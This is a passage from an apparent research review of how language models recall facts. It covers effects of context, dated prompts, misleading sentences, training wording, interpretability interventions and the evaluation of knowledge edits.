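| Native language | 130 | 94.9% | 90.8% |
| Continent | 212 | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Manufacturer | 35 | 71.1% | 74.9% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops little for continents because there are few to choose from. The drop also varies by language. For native languages, average accuracy fell by about 4 points in English, 6 in Japanese, 7 in Chinese, 8 in Arabic and 11 in Korean.

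Larger LLaMA and Gemma models generally lost less than smaller ones, but not on every relation. On English capitals, the loss fell from 7.2 points in the smallest LLaMA model to 2.1 in the largest, but in Gemma it rose from 5.7 to 12.2.

The averages combine gains and losses. In the stories, the smallest LLaMA model missed 33 capitals that it had given when asked directly. Its accuracy fell by the equivalent of only 24 facts, so it must also have given nine capitals that it had missed when asked directly. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 10 capitals and gained 13. Some of these changes might appear between any two wordings of a question. Liu and colleagues didn't test a second direct wording, so it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from the indirect reference.

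The stories still name the subject, "Germany", in full, and the MLPs at that token can enrich it much as they would in a template. But the end of the prompt is different, because the nearest name there is "Alex". The last position has to attend back past "Alex" to "Germany", or read the answer from a token in between, such as "country", that has already taken in information about Germany. Recall could fail at any of these steps. Liu and colleagues measured only the answers, so they can't tell whether the model failed to enrich "Germany" or failed to read from it.

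A real description, such as "the flying-saucer tower", would be a harder test for an account centred on the last subject token. If the model needs its early layers to work out which tower is meant, enrichment would have to start later than it does at "Needle", with fewer layers left. None of the nine stories tests this.

### What a description can hold

If a text names someone and then describes them, the description might also carry information about who they are. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, tested this in Qwen3-8B with 100 famous names. Each prompt includes a name, for example on a visitor's badge, and the model has to repeat it, so the task is copying rather than recall.

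They blocked attention to the name by setting its attention weight to zero after the softmax. This leaves the weights on all other tokens unchanged, so a change in the output can't come from extra attention to those tokens. The attention knockout of Geva and colleagues blocks attention before the softmax, which raises the weights on all other tokens.

When the last position could not attend to the name, the model nearly always gave a wrong name or none, so the words around the name evidently did not hold the answer. Adding "a physicist" after "Einstein" led to substantially more correct answers, though most were still wrong. Descriptions of someone else did not help, and "a human" hardly helped. He and colleagues conclude that a description can hold information about a person if it is true and closely associated with them.

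A simpler explanation is that the model guessed the name from the profession. Einstein is an obvious guess for "a physicist", as are many others on the list for their professions, such as Shakespeare and Mozart. The two controls don't rule this out, because a wrong description would produce a wrong guess and "a human" would produce no particular guess. Putting "a physicist" after a meaningless placeholder would show how often the model outputs "Einstein" when his name isn't in the prompt.

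In another experiment, which is more informative about surrounding text, they let the last position attend to the name but stopped the other words from doing so. The model then often gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five templates, it often failed to identify the person, and the last position's attention to the name dropped sharply in the late layers. Restoring that attention brought back nearly all the answers. The surrounding words had therefore helped the last position attend to the name, even though they didn't contain it. Letting them attend to the name in only layers 5 and 6 of 36 improved the results greatly.

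If recall works similarly, the words between "Space Needle" and the point where the model predicts the city may affect how well late attention finds "Needle". Blocking those words would then hurt the answer even if they held no information about Seattle.

### A date in front of the name

Text before the name can also change what the model retrieves at the name. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied facts that depend on the year. The right continuation of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is "Real Madrid", but with 2020 it is "Juventus". They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on dated facts from Wikidata, keeping only subjects for which a model gave correct, different answers for at least two years.

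Attention knockout showed that the year enters the computation in two places. The answer got worse when the subject's tokens could not attend to the year in early-to-middle layers, and when the last position could not attend to it from the middle layers onwards. Preventing the relation's words from attending to the year made little difference.

They then copied the state at the last subject token from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another year. In the Ronaldo example, this means copying the state at "Ronaldo" from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt. The copied state raised the score of the answer for its own year and lowered the score of the other year's answer, while the scores of the subject's remaining answers changed little. A general difference between the two years, estimated from other subjects, produced at most about a quarter of this effect, so the year had changed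 the state in a way specific to the subject.

This supports the importance of the last subject token, but it also means that enrichment can add different attributes to the same name depending on the text before it. A template that begins with "Cristiano Ronaldo" has no earlier text to alter the result.

At the last position, attention brings in the year and the MLPs turn it into a preference for one answer. When Niwa and colleagues transferred only what attention brings from the year to the last position, they recovered 37–49% of the difference between the two prompts. They recovered almost nothing when they also held the MLPs at that position fixed.

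To see how the two routes combine, they blocked all attention to the year and then reopened one route or both. The gain $G$ is the resulting rise in the right answer's logit relative to a competing answer's. On average,

$$G_{\text{subject}} + G_{\text{last position}} \approx G_{\text{both}}$$

The sum was within 5% of the joint gain in three models and 7% below it in the fourth. Together, the two routes accounted for 69–90% of the year's full effect, so some of the effect passes through other tokens.

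How much the last subject token matters depends on the relation, even within a single sentence frame. For political offices, 64–75% of the combined gain came through the subject, compared with only 20–46% for sports teams.

Niwa and colleagues also looked for heads whose attention to the subject changed with the relation. Removing what the 10% of heads most sensitive to the relation read from the last subject token changed the top prediction in 52–67% of prompts, compared with 8–12% for random heads with similar contributions. This suggests that the relation guides attribute extraction more than Chughtai and colleagues found with their 106 prompts.

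All of these prompts put the year before the subject. In "Cristiano Ronaldo, who in 2010 played for", the causal mask prevents the name from attending to the year, so the year could affect the answer only through the last position and the tokens in between. Niwa and colleagues did not test this order because they expected any English version to introduce other differences, such as unusual syntax.

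### Sentences that suggest another answer

Including a year in the prompt helps the model select among facts it has learned, but other text can make it output something that matches none of them. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) call this context hijacking in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*. GPT-2 normally outputs "Paris" as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but it outputs "Chicago" when the prompt starts with the true sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago". LLaMA-7B also output "Chicago" after eight repetitions of the sentence.

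Jiang and colleagues used CounterFact to test whether text placed before a prompt changes recall. For a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where the record's false object is Guam, they added "Do not think of Guam" and repeated it up to five times. They also tried true statements, such as that the tower is not in Guam. They measured how often the false object became more probable than the true one, and this rate rose with the number of repetitions in GPT-2, Gemma and LLaMA-2-7B. The measure compares only two words, so Guam could be more probable than Paris while the model still gives a third answer.

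They propose that the model works as an associative memory, in which words in the context serve as clues whatever the sentence means. "France" and "capital" are both clues to "Paris". They formalize this with an artificial task in which each token $z$ is a string of binary features. The model sees several tokens and has to name a hidden target $z^*$. Each token except the last, which always carries information about the target, comes from the distribution

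$$p(z \mid z^*) = \omega\,\pi(z \mid z^*) + (1-\omega)\,\text{Unif}(z)$$

With probability $\omega$, the token is a clue. Otherwise it is random. The clues come from a set of tokens that excludes the target, and those that share more features with it are more likely:

$$\pi(z \mid z^*) \propto e^{-D_H(z,\,z^*)/\beta}$$

Here $D_H$ counts the features in which two tokens differ, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the probability falls. A transformer with one attention layer and no MLP can solve the task. Attention gathers the clues, and the value matrix maps their combination to the target.

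In such a memory, "not in Chicago" is as good a clue to Chicago as "in Chicago". The theory also fits the finding that the word "France" can make a model prefer the false answer "French", which simple copying wouldn't explain. But the artificial task leaves out word order by design, so it can't show that real models ignore "not".

Larger models don't seem to ignore the word "not". *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) compared prompts that state a false capital with prompts that deny it. Adding "not" had little effect in the smallest Pythia model tested, but in the largest, with 12 billion parameters, it reduced the share of prompts on which the model preferred the false capital by 42 percentage points. Hijacking may therefore be strongest in small models, although none of these experiments shows what happens inside the model at the subject's name.

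### A memory head for capitals

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for the components that determine whether a model repeats a false claim from its prompt or recalls the fact it learned in training. Each prompt states a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, then asks for that country's capital. They paired every country with every other country's capital, which gave 62,992 prompts.

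For each attention head $h$, they calculated how much it favours the stated city over the remembered one:

$$\Delta_h = r_h W_h\,(u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}})$$

The vector $r_h$ is the head's output, $W_h$ is the head's part of the layer's output matrix, and $u$ is the vector the model uses to score a word. A head with a consistently negative value is called a "memory head". In Pythia-1.4b, the researchers chose head 7 in layer 15 and multiplied its value vectors by −0.7.

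| Answer | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| City stated in the prompt | 26% | 86.2% |
| Remembered capital | 43% | 4% |

Because the factor is negative, the change reverses the head's contribution instead of removing it, so the table overstates how much the model normally depends on this head. Amplifying the head raised the share of remembered capitals only from 43% to 50%, so the head can't produce them by itself.

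The effect did not carry over to CounterFact. Scaling the same head by the same factor made both the stated and the remembered answers less common and invalid answers more common. The likely reason is that the head mainly handles places, since the words its weights promote most strongly include many geographical terms. It resembles the heads Chughtai and colleagues describe, which specialize in one kind of attribute. Yu and colleagues therefore found a component for recalling places rather than a general switch between memory and context.

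### The same contest in other words

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families. They confirmed that larger models generally favour remembered answers more, but they also found that the wording of the question could matter more than anything else. They kept the false statement the same and changed only the request that followed it. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B preferred the remembered capital in:

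- 0.0% of prompts that ended with a question and "A:"
- 71.0% of prompts that ended with "The capital of Poland is" or the same words for another country
- 95.0% of prompts that put "Of course" before those words.

The GPT-2 models varied by only 7 to 16 points, but most of the newer models varied far more. The question may lead the model to treat the false statement as a passage to read, while "Of course" may suggest that what follows is common knowledge.

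Unrelated text between the false statement and the question also changed how often models took their answer from the statement, but in no consistent direction. In Pythia-2.8b, 128 tokens about plant cells raised the rate from 29% to 93%. In one Ministral model, the same text lowered it by 38.8 points.

Qwen3-14B can recall these capitals, so its 0.0% result doesn't mean it lacks the facts. Any study that uses one template to measure whether a model relies on memory or context could reach the opposite conclusion with another template. A search for memory heads could also depend on the template, since the heads that determine which source the model uses after a question may differ from those that do so after "Of course".

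### Facts the model lacks and facts that lose

A model may answer wrongly after a misleading sentence because it never learned the fact, because it learned the fact but didn't retrieve it in this run, or because it retrieved the fact but gave another answer a higher score.

When a model repeats a false statement from its context, the output alone doesn't show whether recall failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recall adds 5 to the logit of "Warsaw" and 1 to that of "London", and that the false statement adds another 6 to "London". The model answers "London", whose logit is now higher by 7 to 5, even though recall worked exactly as it would have without the statement. The model would also have answered "London" if it had retrieved nothing.

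Fouilhé and colleagues tested recall without any false statement to identify facts that the models lack. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters never completed a prompt about a book with its author, so they had no remembered answer to override when they gave the author named in a false statement. For capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters were right at least 85% of the time without a false statement, which means the remembered answer did compete with the false one. The recall test used incomplete sentences, while the main tests with false statements used questions. Part of the gap between their results could come from this difference in wording.

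Yu and colleagues provide some evidence that other parts of the model can outweigh the memory heads. They selected these heads using equal numbers of prompts that the model answered with the stated city and with the remembered one. Some heads consistently favoured the remembered capital across these prompts, which suggests that they still did so in many runs where the model answered with the stated city.

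Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tried to restore a model's remembered answers to questions it gets right on their own but wrong after a misleading sentence. They averaged the model's states at the false object in sentences that apply that object to the subject, and separately in sentences that mention it in an irrelevant way. They used the difference between the two averages as a direction to add to the state at the false object.

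Before the change from copying to recall, the models answered almost no PopQA questions correctly. Adding the direction in an early layer restored up to 66% of the answers in Gemma2-2B, 74% in T5Gemma-2B and 25% in the smaller OLMo-2-1B. The direction had to be multiplied by 30, compared with 3 for the opposite change, and adding it made the output less fluent.

The intervention weakens the false answer without changing the subject, so these models can recall many of the facts once the false answer interferes less. But it acts early in the network, before the model has determined its answer, so it doesn't show whether recall was already happening in the original run or happened only because of the intervention.

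### Grounded and ungrounded answers

Causal tracing can test more directly whether an answer depends on the subject's name. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (Monea, Peyrard and colleagues, 2023) introduced Fakepedia, a collection of generated paragraphs that contradict facts a model knows. One paragraph places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the model then answers "Rome", the answer counts as grounded in the text, and any other answer counts as ungrounded.

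Their version of causal tracing replaces the subject's tokens with a special token that stands for no word, so it needs no random noise. It then restores the states at one token in all layers at once, with separate tests for MLPs, attention and the full state. The effect is the share of the lost probability that the restoration recovers.

In both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, restoring the MLPs at the last subject token had a strong effect on ungrounded answers, but no component stood out for grounded answers. A classifier trained on 18 of these effects distinguished the two kinds of answer in GPT-2 XL with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The effects of the MLPs at the last subject tokens were the most useful for telling them apart.

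This is the closest evidence so far that the last subject token keeps its role when a paragraph comes first. It is weaker evidence about layers, because restoring all of them together can't separate the early site's effect from that of the rest of the network. The ungrounded answers may also include some that are neither recalled nor taken from the text, such as "Naples" for the Eiffel Tower.

Monea and colleagues conclude that grounding is spread over many components, but their method alone could create this impression. It damages the subject's name but leaves the word "Rome" in the paragraph, and the model may be able to copy "Rome" with little help from the name. If so, damaging the name would do little to the answer, and restoring it would have little effect, as with the fact-free Wikipedia sentences that Saynova and colleagues traced. Damaging "Rome" in the paragraph would be a better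 way to find the components that ground the answer.

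## Whether training ties a fact to the wording it was learned in

A model that has learned a fact may state it after one prompt and not after another, even when neither prompt suggests a wrong answer. This can happen because training on the text "The capital of X is Y" adjusts the weights to make Y more likely after exactly those words. It doesn't reward the model for producing Y after "X's capital is" or "Capital of X:", so the model can do that only if the adjustment carries over to those wordings.

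When a model fails to recall a real fact, it is hard to tell whether it never learned the fact or can't retrieve it from that prompt, because the training data may state the fact in thousands of ways. Researchers have therefore taught models invented facts, so that they could control every sentence that states them.

### Practice with other forms of request

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated learning from retrieval by training in two stages. They started with Pythia-410M, a small pretrained model, and invented 2,000 pairs of countries and capitals. In the first stage, they trained one copy of the model on 1,000 of the pairs written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." They trained another copy on the same pairs written as statements and in four other forms, including "Capital of A: B." and a question with its answer.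 In the second stage, they trained both copies identically on the other 1,000 pairs, all written as statements. Any difference in how well the two copies retrieve the second set of pairs must come from the first stage.

The table shows how often each copy produced the right capital for 300 of the later pairs:

| Request | Statements only | Five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" (training form) | 99.5% | 99.7% |
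| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" (list form) | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |

A second experiment, in which the models learned capitals together with four other relations, gave nearly the same result. The two models scored 98.3% and 99.9% on the training form, but 0.2% and 97.0% on the list form.

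The statement-only model still scored 0% on the list form after four times as much second-stage training, so it had not just learned the facts less well. Jang and colleagues also generated two new sets of pairs and ranked only the 2,000 candidate capitals. The gap between the models was still 97 and 89 percentage points, so the statement-only model was not just continuing the list with something other than a capital.

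The facts in the first stage hardly needed to resemble the later ones. Practice on currencies raised the score on the list form to 90.0%, and practice on capitals assigned to the wrong countries raised it to 63.9%. The model learned how to respond to a form of request and could then apply this to facts it had only seen as statements.

### The last words before the answer

Small changes at the end of a request had large effects on accuracy. In the experiment with five relations, changing the list form's colon to "is" raised the statement-only model's accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. Jang and colleagues also tested sixteen requests that shared zero to four final tokens with the training sentence. Average accuracy was 2% with one shared token, 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four. They conclude that retrieval depends mainly on the words just before the answer.

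Word order may explain part of this result. The country comes before the relation in all three requests with one shared token, such as "For X, the capital is", but after it in the training sentence and in all twelve requests with more shared tokens. Because of the causal mask, the state at X can't depend on the word "capital" if that word comes later. If the model learned to add Y at the country's name only when "capital of" precedes it, a request like "X's capital is" would fail regardless of its last words.

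The five-form model's results fit this explanation. All five of its practice forms contain "capital of X", and the two requests on which it scored lowest, "X's capital is" and "X capital:", both start with the country. Jang and colleagues point out that these requests also share no pair of adjacent tokens with any practice form, so the experiment can't separate the explanations. Copying the state at X from the training form into "X's capital is" would help separate them.

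Text further back made almost no difference. When Jang and colleagues put the same unrelated 30-token passage before every request, the list form stayed at 0% for the statement-only model and rose slightly, from 97.7% to 99.5%, for the other model. The training may explain this, because the second stage scattered the statements among Wikipedia sentences, about seven sentences apart, so the model learned each capital after unrelated prose. Putting a paragraph about the country itself before the request would be a harder test.

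### A direction that restores retrieval

The statement-only model scores 99.5% on "The capital of X is" but 2.4% on "The capital of X:". Word order can't explain the difference, because the two requests are identical through the country's name. The model's states are therefore identical up to that point, including anything that enrichment added, so the failure must arise at the last position.

Jang and colleagues tested that position by replacing its state in the list form with the state from the training form. At layer 4 of 24, this raised accuracy on the list form from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite replacement lowered accuracy on the training form from 99.7% to 2.3%. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect. When the new state came from a request about another country, the model still named the right capital for the country in its prompt 95.1% of the time.

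Much of this effect lies along one direction. To find it, Jang and colleagues used a relation word that has nothing to do with capitals. They compared the last state $h$ after "The value of $c$ is" with the last state after "The value of $c$:", and averaged the difference over 300 countries $c$:

$$u = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{c}\big(h_{\text{is}}(c) - h_{\text{colon}}(c)\big)$$

They then added this direction to the last state of a failing request:

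$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \|r\|\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}$$

Here $r$ is the average difference between the states of the training form and the failing form, and its length sets the step size. Accuracy rose from 0% to 92.1% on the list form and from 2.4% to 98.3% on "The capital of X:".

The direction also transferred between domains. A direction from the birth-year experiment restored 91.0% of the capitals on the list form, and one from the capitals experiment restored 96.9% of the birth years, compared with 97.1% for the birth-year direction itself. This is not very remarkable, because both directions compare "is" with a colon after "The value of", and swapping countries for people barely changes the result. The transfer shows that the model represents these endings in much the same way whatever the subject.

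The direction is the same for every country, so it can't specify which capital is correct. The weights must already hold the association between X and Y, and the failed prompt fails to trigger its recall. A failed prompt is therefore poor evidence that a fact is missing. But the direction doesn't show which weights hold the association. Attention might read Y from the country's state only when the last position's state resembles the one after "is". Or MLPs at the last position might hold the association and respond only when such a state is combined with information about X. Both are compatible with query localization, Chen and colleagues' view that the wording determines which neurons are used.

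The state before the answer also matters while the model is learning. Jang and colleagues repeated the second stage with the same statements, but shifted this state towards the states that other forms produce. They then tested the model without the shift on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to calculate the shift. Accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after training without a shift and 10.0% after training with a random one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 99.3%, 48.2% and 72.2%. Random shifts helped considerably there, so variety in the state may be enough to produce part of the benefit.

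Qwen also answered 60.3% of the list requests without any practice in the first stage. It had probably learned more about such formats in pretraining, so how strongly a new fact is tied to its wording depends on what the model already knows.

### Biographies in a fixed order

Earlier work found that a fact can be tied to the text before it as well as to the last few words. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. In the basic version, each person has one biography, which lists the attributes in this order and gives the full name only in the first sentence.

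Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies, which the models memorized almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and asked the same questions about the other half. Accuracy was 9.7% when each person had one biography and 96.6% when each had five with different wordings and shuffled sentences. Five wordings with the sentences in a fixed order gave 41%, and five shuffled versions of the same sentences gave 70%, so varying the order helped at least as much as varying the wording.

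The training objective explains why. For a person $s$ with attributes $a_1$ to $a_6$, the model learns to predict the employer from

$$P(a_5 \mid s, a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4)$$

but a question requires $P(a_5 \mid s)$. The model doesn't need the name to succeed in training. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 possible birth cities, which makes about 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people. These two attributes alone nearly always identify the person. A model can memorize that whoever was born on that day in Princeton works at Meta, without linking the employer to the name.

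Allen-Zhu and Li used two probes to check whether this happens. Each is a linear classifier trained on states from the model's last layer, with the model kept fixed except for a small adjustment to its embeddings.

- The position probe reads a biography and tries to predict every later attribute from the position just before each attribute. With one fixed biography per person, it predicted the employer about 2% of the time until the position right before the employer, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five varied and shuffled biographies, accuracy was nearly 100% from the earliest position, before the text had stated any attribute.
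- The query probe gives the model only the person's name, with a start and an end token around it, and tries to predict all six attributes. Its accuracy closely followed the accuracy on questions after fine-tuning.

Training on varied biographies made the attributes readable from the name, as the subject-enrichment account requires. In models trained on only one fixed version of each biography, tracing at the last subject token would restore little for most attributes, even though the model could recite the whole biography.

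Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-3B, which had already been through ordinary pretraining. After training on 10,000 fixed biographies and then on questions, the model correctly answered 78.9% of new questions about the birth date, which comes first in each biography, but only 16.4% about the employer, which comes fifth. Their probes suggest that the length of the preceding text caused more of the mismatch than the change from statement to question. Their work has not been peer reviewed.

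The results for the biographies and the capitals are consistent with each other. In a fixed biography, the sentences before the answer are the same every time and help the model predict it. The prose around Jang and colleagues' statements carried no information about the capitals, so using it would not have helped the model predict them.

### Adding access after a fact is learned

Allen-Zhu and Li found that no amount of fine-tuning on questions made up for the fixed biographies. Training on questions and biographies together worked, giving 86.6% accuracy on people whose questions the model had never seen. Adding another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each also worked. It raised accuracy on people with only one biography from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own texts stayed the same. As with the capitals, training on some facts made others accessible. General text from Wikipedia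 and books did not have this effect.

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, show that later fine-tuning can sometimes let a model recall facts in wordings other than the one it learned them in. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to memorize invented facts, each written as a subject, a meaningless marker and an object. The model then retrieved only 36% of the answers when questions were worded ordinarily. After one round of fine-tuning on 50 facts per relation with a single ordinary prompt, this rose to 76%. For facts about authors, fine-tuning on a single fact with a single prompt was enough to reach about 75% on wordings the model had not practised.

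The memorized triples probably differ from the biographies because only the subject and the marker come before the object, so the model has to use the subject to predict the object. In a biography, it can use the other attributes instead. Fine-tuning can teach the model that a question means the same as the marker, but it can't easily link the name to the object if the model never formed that link.

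Other controlled studies also found that varied statements help. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), low variety harmed recall in new contexts, while recall in the trained contexts stayed nearly perfect. However, facts that appeared in more templates took longer to learn. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that varied statements also helped Qwen3 models apply a fact and combine it with others.

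All these experiments differ from pretraining, where a common fact appears in many wordings and orders, and training on other facts covers almost every form of request. The benefit of paraphrases also varies. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), they helped models with at least 7 billion parameters but slightly harmed one with 1 billion, and larger training batches removed part of the benefit.

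### Facts that models reproduce but don't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same gap in 13 large models, using 2,150 real facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had "encoded" a fact, they gave it the original article up to the point where the object appears, typically about 100 words. The model had to either complete the sentence or answer a question placed at the end of the passage. To test whether it "knew" the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, using two wordings to ask for the object and two to ask for the subject.

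Each model answered every question eight times. With $c_q$ correct and $i_q$ incorrect answers, the grade for question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

A fact counts as encoded if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tests with the passage. It counts as known only if the grade is above 0.5 on all four questions.

By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% when they answered without reasoning first. When models designed for reasoning did reason first, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This difference suggests that thinking often helps a model recall facts it has stored, though the facts it has not encoded may also be harder to work out.

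The definitions widen the gap between encoded and known facts, because a model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes one test, but as knowing it only if it passes four. If a model had an 80% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would encode 96% of the facts and know 41%. The definitions don't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of its encoded facts even on the two questions that ask for the object.

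The passage might also help a model infer an answer it hasn't stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude objects that are easy to guess. The test directly shows that these models produce some facts in running text but not in response to an isolated question. Experiments with templates never examine such facts, because they keep only the prompts that the model completes correctly.

The specific phrasing of the question didn't seem to be the cause. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that reuse the article's phrases with natural rephrasings and found no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. Because the tests compared overall distributions, they could miss gains on some facts if there were losses on about as many others, but they should have detected a strong dependence on the article's words. These models have had extensive practice with questions, so they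 are probably closer to the five-form model than to the statement-only one. The direction of the question mattered more. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked for the object and 74% when asked for the subject, though on multiple-choice questions models did no worse when asked for the subject.

### Whether rare facts depend more on wording

If wording matters, it should matter most for rare facts. Suppose that 5% of the texts stating any given fact use a particular wording. A fact that appears in three training texts then has an 86% chance ($0.95^3$) of never appearing in that wording. For a fact that appears in 100 texts, the chance is 0.6%. The model has therefore probably seen a common fact in most wordings, so it can likely recall the fact from most requests. Practice that carries over from other facts should weaken this effect, as it did for the people with only one biography.

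Calderon and colleagues' results support part of the prediction. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second, so rare facts seem harder to recall outside their original passage.

But requiring a model to pass all four questions exaggerates this difference. If a model had a 96% chance of passing each question for popular facts and an 89% chance for rare ones, independently of the others, it would count as knowing 85% and 63% of them, while the gap in encoding would be only about one point. Real answers about the same fact aren't independent, so this can't account for the whole difference. Page views are also only a rough guide to how many wordings a model has seen. There are no separate results on wording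 for rare facts, so the gap could come from generally weaker associations.

A change of language is an extreme change of wording. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence from a Persian dataset that mentioned the subject of any of their 500 facts, then continued training an English model on the remaining text. They then tested the model in Persian on the facts it got right in English, with five possible answers each. For subjects that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the English data, accuracy was close to that of a model never trained on Persian. For subjects that appear between 100,000 and 10 million times, accuracy was 46–51%.

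This result may be weaker support for the prediction than it looks, because the model may not have learned the rare facts in the first place. On facts about Persian-related subjects, most of which are rare in the English data, it chose the right answer in English only 21.1% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. Many of its correct English answers were therefore probably lucky guesses, which would not carry over into Persian. The results for common facts are more informative. Even for subjects that appear 1 to 10 million times in English, the model reached only 51% in Persian, compared with 82% for a model trained on the full Persian text. In this model, frequent exposure to a fact in English did not make it reliably accessible in Persian, though Oji and colleagues tested only one pair of languages, which use different scripts, and the model had only 572 million parameters.

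## Whether edits made on templates hold in free text

If a model uses the early site for ordinary text as it does for templates, an edit there should affect whatever it writes about the subject. For example, a model edited to locate the Space Needle in Paris should not recommend it in a travel plan for Seattle. Edits that pass the usual tests often fail in freer text, but many of the possible reasons are unrelated to where the model stores the fact.

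### What the usual scores measure

The three usual scores are called efficacy (success on the edited prompt), generalization (success on paraphrases) and specificity (unchanged facts about neighbouring subjects). In the original CounterFact tests, an edit from $o$ to $o^*$ succeeds on a prompt $p$ if

$$P[o^* \mid p] > P[o \mid p]$$

An edit counts as a success if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the original one. For example, an edit from "Seattle" to "Paris" counts if "Paris" has a probability of 0.03 and "Seattle" 0.02, even if the model would actually write "the".

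Later evaluations often compare the model's output with the target token by token, using teacher forcing. At each step, the evaluator gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the target, whatever the model itself would have written. For a target of $T$ tokens, the score is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{match} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_w P(w \mid p, o^*_{<t}) = o^*_t\Big]$$

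Suppose the target is "Horacio Coppola", split into "Hor", "acio", "Copp" and "ola". A model that would begin with "Hans" gets the first token wrong. The evaluator then supplies "Hor", the model continues correctly, and it scores 75% for a name it would not have written. The evaluator also stops after four tokens, so the score doesn't reflect anything false the model would have added.

### From matching tokens to answering questions

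Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this procedure with a more realistic one:

| | Editing evaluation | Realistic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question alone | "Please answer the question", then the question |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | The model continues from its own output |
| End of the answer | Length of the target | A stop token, such as a full stop or line break |
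| Score | Share of matching tokens | GPT-4o-mini judges the answer right or wrong |

The QAEdit benchmark combines questions from three existing collections, one of which consists of real Google searches. Only answers that the unedited model got wrong were edited, and the original model was restored after each edit. Success was about 96% in the editing evaluation, but 38.5% in the realistic one for Llama-2-7b-chat, averaged over six editing methods.

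This average overstates the problem for ROME, which scored 58.5%. GRACE and WISE, two methods that keep edits in an added memory, scored 1.2% and 21.6%. On CounterFact, ROME's success in three models fell from 97–100% in the editing evaluation to 84–88% in the realistic one. On paraphrases, its success was only 42–47% in the first and 42–49% in the second. For these edits, changing the wording reduced success more than changing the evaluation did.

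To find out which settings matter, Yang and colleagues changed them one at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8b. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Evaluation | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing evaluation | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| With an instruction before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Without teacher forcing | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
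| With GPT-4o-mini as the judge | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| With natural stopping | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

For ROME, natural stopping accounts for 22.7 of the 42.9 points lost, or about 53%. Removing teacher forcing accounts for 18%, the judge for 16% and the instruction for 13%.

These shares depend on the order in which the changes are made. Without the instruction, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by only 1.8 points, but natural stopping lowered it by 47.6. The instruction lowers the score in the editing evaluation and raises it under natural stopping, apparently because it helps the model end its answer.

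In many of the failures under natural stopping, the edited model recalls the new object but then keeps generating text. One model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name, which the judge is instructed to count as an error. Another gave the right answer, "Mary Kom", and continued with irrelevant information about boxing. ROME optimizes the probability of the new object and does nothing to make the model stop after it, so these errors reveal little about where the model stores the fact. It would help to know how often an unedited model also gives a correct answer and then repeats it or adds irrelevant text.

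Many edits in succession cause a different problem. After 1,000 ROME edits, the accumulated changes had damaged the three models themselves. They answered only about 0.1% of the QAEdit questions correctly in the realistic evaluation, and just 3–11% even in the editing evaluation. They also lost most of the unrelated facts used to test specificity.

### Articles about an edited subject

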